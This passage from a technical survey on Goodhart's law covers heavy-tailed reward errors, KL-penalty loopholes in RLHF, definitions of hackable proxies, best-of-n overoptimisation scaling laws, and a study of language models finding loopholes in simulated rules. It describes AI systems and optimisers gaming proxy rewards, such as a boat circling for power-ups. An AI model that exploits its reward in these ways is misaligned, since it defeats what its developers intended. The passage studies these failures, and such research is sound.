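Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also split the score into value and error. They calculated how the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of value and their tail is light enough, the average value grows without limit, as long as value has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value falls back to that of an unselected candidate, because selection then favours only larger errors.

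Suppose a candidate scores 20. If value and error are both standard normal, 10 points of each is about e^100 times as likely as 20 points of error alone. But if value is still normal and the chance of an error above x is 1/x², an error above 20 occurs once in 400 candidates, while a value above 10 is rarer than one in 10²³. In that case, nearly every candidate that scores 20 has an ordinary value and a huge error.

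*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse outcome in a similar model. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower value among the top scores.

Whether the error is independent of the candidate's quality matters as well as how heavy its tail is. In the worked example, no error exceeds 6, so the tail is as light as possible, yet the winner's value still collapses because the exploit replaces good performance. Suppose instead that the fault added 6 points to one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality. A search of a million draws would find about 1,000 candidates with the bonus and pick the best of them. Its value would be about 3.2, which is less than the 4.9 the search would reach without the fault but much better than zero. Most of the exploits in earlier sections replace the task, as when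 a robot stands still instead of walking. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

Their main concern was a common safeguard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. This method trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a *reward model*, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which is the average over the trained model's answers of

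ln(new probability / original probability)

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the original model. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x². A model that gets a reward of a million once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by 10. Its divergence from the original is less than 0.0002.

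Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. The models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model, and only one of the resulting distributions was ambiguous. Samples of that size can easily miss very rare faults, because a fault that occurs once in a million sequences has a 97% chance of being absent from 30,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a gradient-guided search for high-reward sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the Llama model's usual output, so this search did not find an enormous error either.

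### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a score can be safe to raise whatever path the search takes. They call the measured score the proxy and the intended goal the true reward. The two are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B for which

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

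If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and a search that raises it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because choosing a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves fewer rooms clean.

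That guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleans one room. Cleaning both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.9 but cleans 1.8 rooms on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies.

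Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not any search would ever reach them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. This definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. An optimised policy counts as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. But this threshold can be too lenient. If the base policy is random draws, the exploit in the worked example wouldn't count, because it is worth exactly as much as an average candidate.

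### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* is random search over a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as n grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

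They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's, using the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, so that the rank of a single random answer is uniformly distributed. The best of n answers then has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all rank lower. Under that density, ln u averages −1/n, so the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

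With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and how it was trained. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, it peaks at about 1,400 answers, and by 60,000 answers the gold score is 7% below its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

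Larger proxy models and more training data led to better gold scores. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

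*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the divergence formula is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long, varied texts. For short answers, it can greatly overstate how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. The correction changes the horizontal scale of the curves but doesn't affect the finding that gold scores rise and then fall as n grows.

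*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model. They trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The best gold score that each proxy reached rose in line with √(ln M). Their theory treats the answers' true rewards as independent normal values, and proves that the average gain can't exceed

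σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the allowed divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The formula resembles the one for the best of n normal draws, except that the amount of training data also limits the gain. Once K reaches about ln(pM), the data contains no more information to guide selection. Adding data increases the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

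The experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, while √M explained only 80.3%. Both studies used a gold model in place of people, so neither measured the gap between a reward model and what people want.

### Does black-box search exploit more than gradient methods?

Black-box search can use faults that no gradient leads to. In Feldt's brake simulator, for example, the recorded stress dropped suddenly to zero at very large forces. A derivative calculated at smaller forces doesn't reflect the drop, but a search that happens to try a large enough force will record it. Black-box search also scores whole episodes, so it can find a fault that raises the reward long after the action that triggered it, which a gradient method that discounts later rewards may miss. It can also change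 things that have no derivatives, such as the wiring of a circuit or the text of a program.

These advantages are smaller in reinforcement learning, because policy-gradient methods also try actions at random and can find a sudden jump in the score. Reinforcement learning trained both the robot arm that flipped the Lego block and the boat that Skalse and colleagues mention, which went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the race course. If the score comes from a neural network, a search can even follow the network's derivatives directly to inputs that the network scores wrongly.

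Black-box search is also often the weaker optimiser. In the worked example, a search that stops at 100 draws usually finds no exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked quite similar at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. This suggests that, at least for learned reward models, exploitation depends more on how far a method raises the proxy score than on whether it uses gradients.

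The comparisons in earlier sections gave mixed results. It may have been mainly augmented random search that got stuck standing still, but in Qiu and colleagues' small test, only reinforcement learning hacked the reward.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared several methods, giving each the same number of attempts. They built 72 simulated rule systems, in which a language model proposed plans and a simulator scored the outcomes. When a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule to close it and the search continued. Reinforcement learning used gradients to update the language model's weights. The evolutionary baseline did not change the weights and instead had a language model combine and alter earlier candidates.

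In the simulations based on real rules, reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, and the evolutionary baseline found 53%. In the two groups of invented rules with planted loopholes, both methods found 52% in one group, and the baseline found more in the other (59% against 52%). Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights works better than searching without updates, but their results support this only for the simulations based on real rules. The language model that judged the plans rated the baseline's plans as less feasible in all three groups, so some of the baseline's high-scoring plans may have depended on made-up details.
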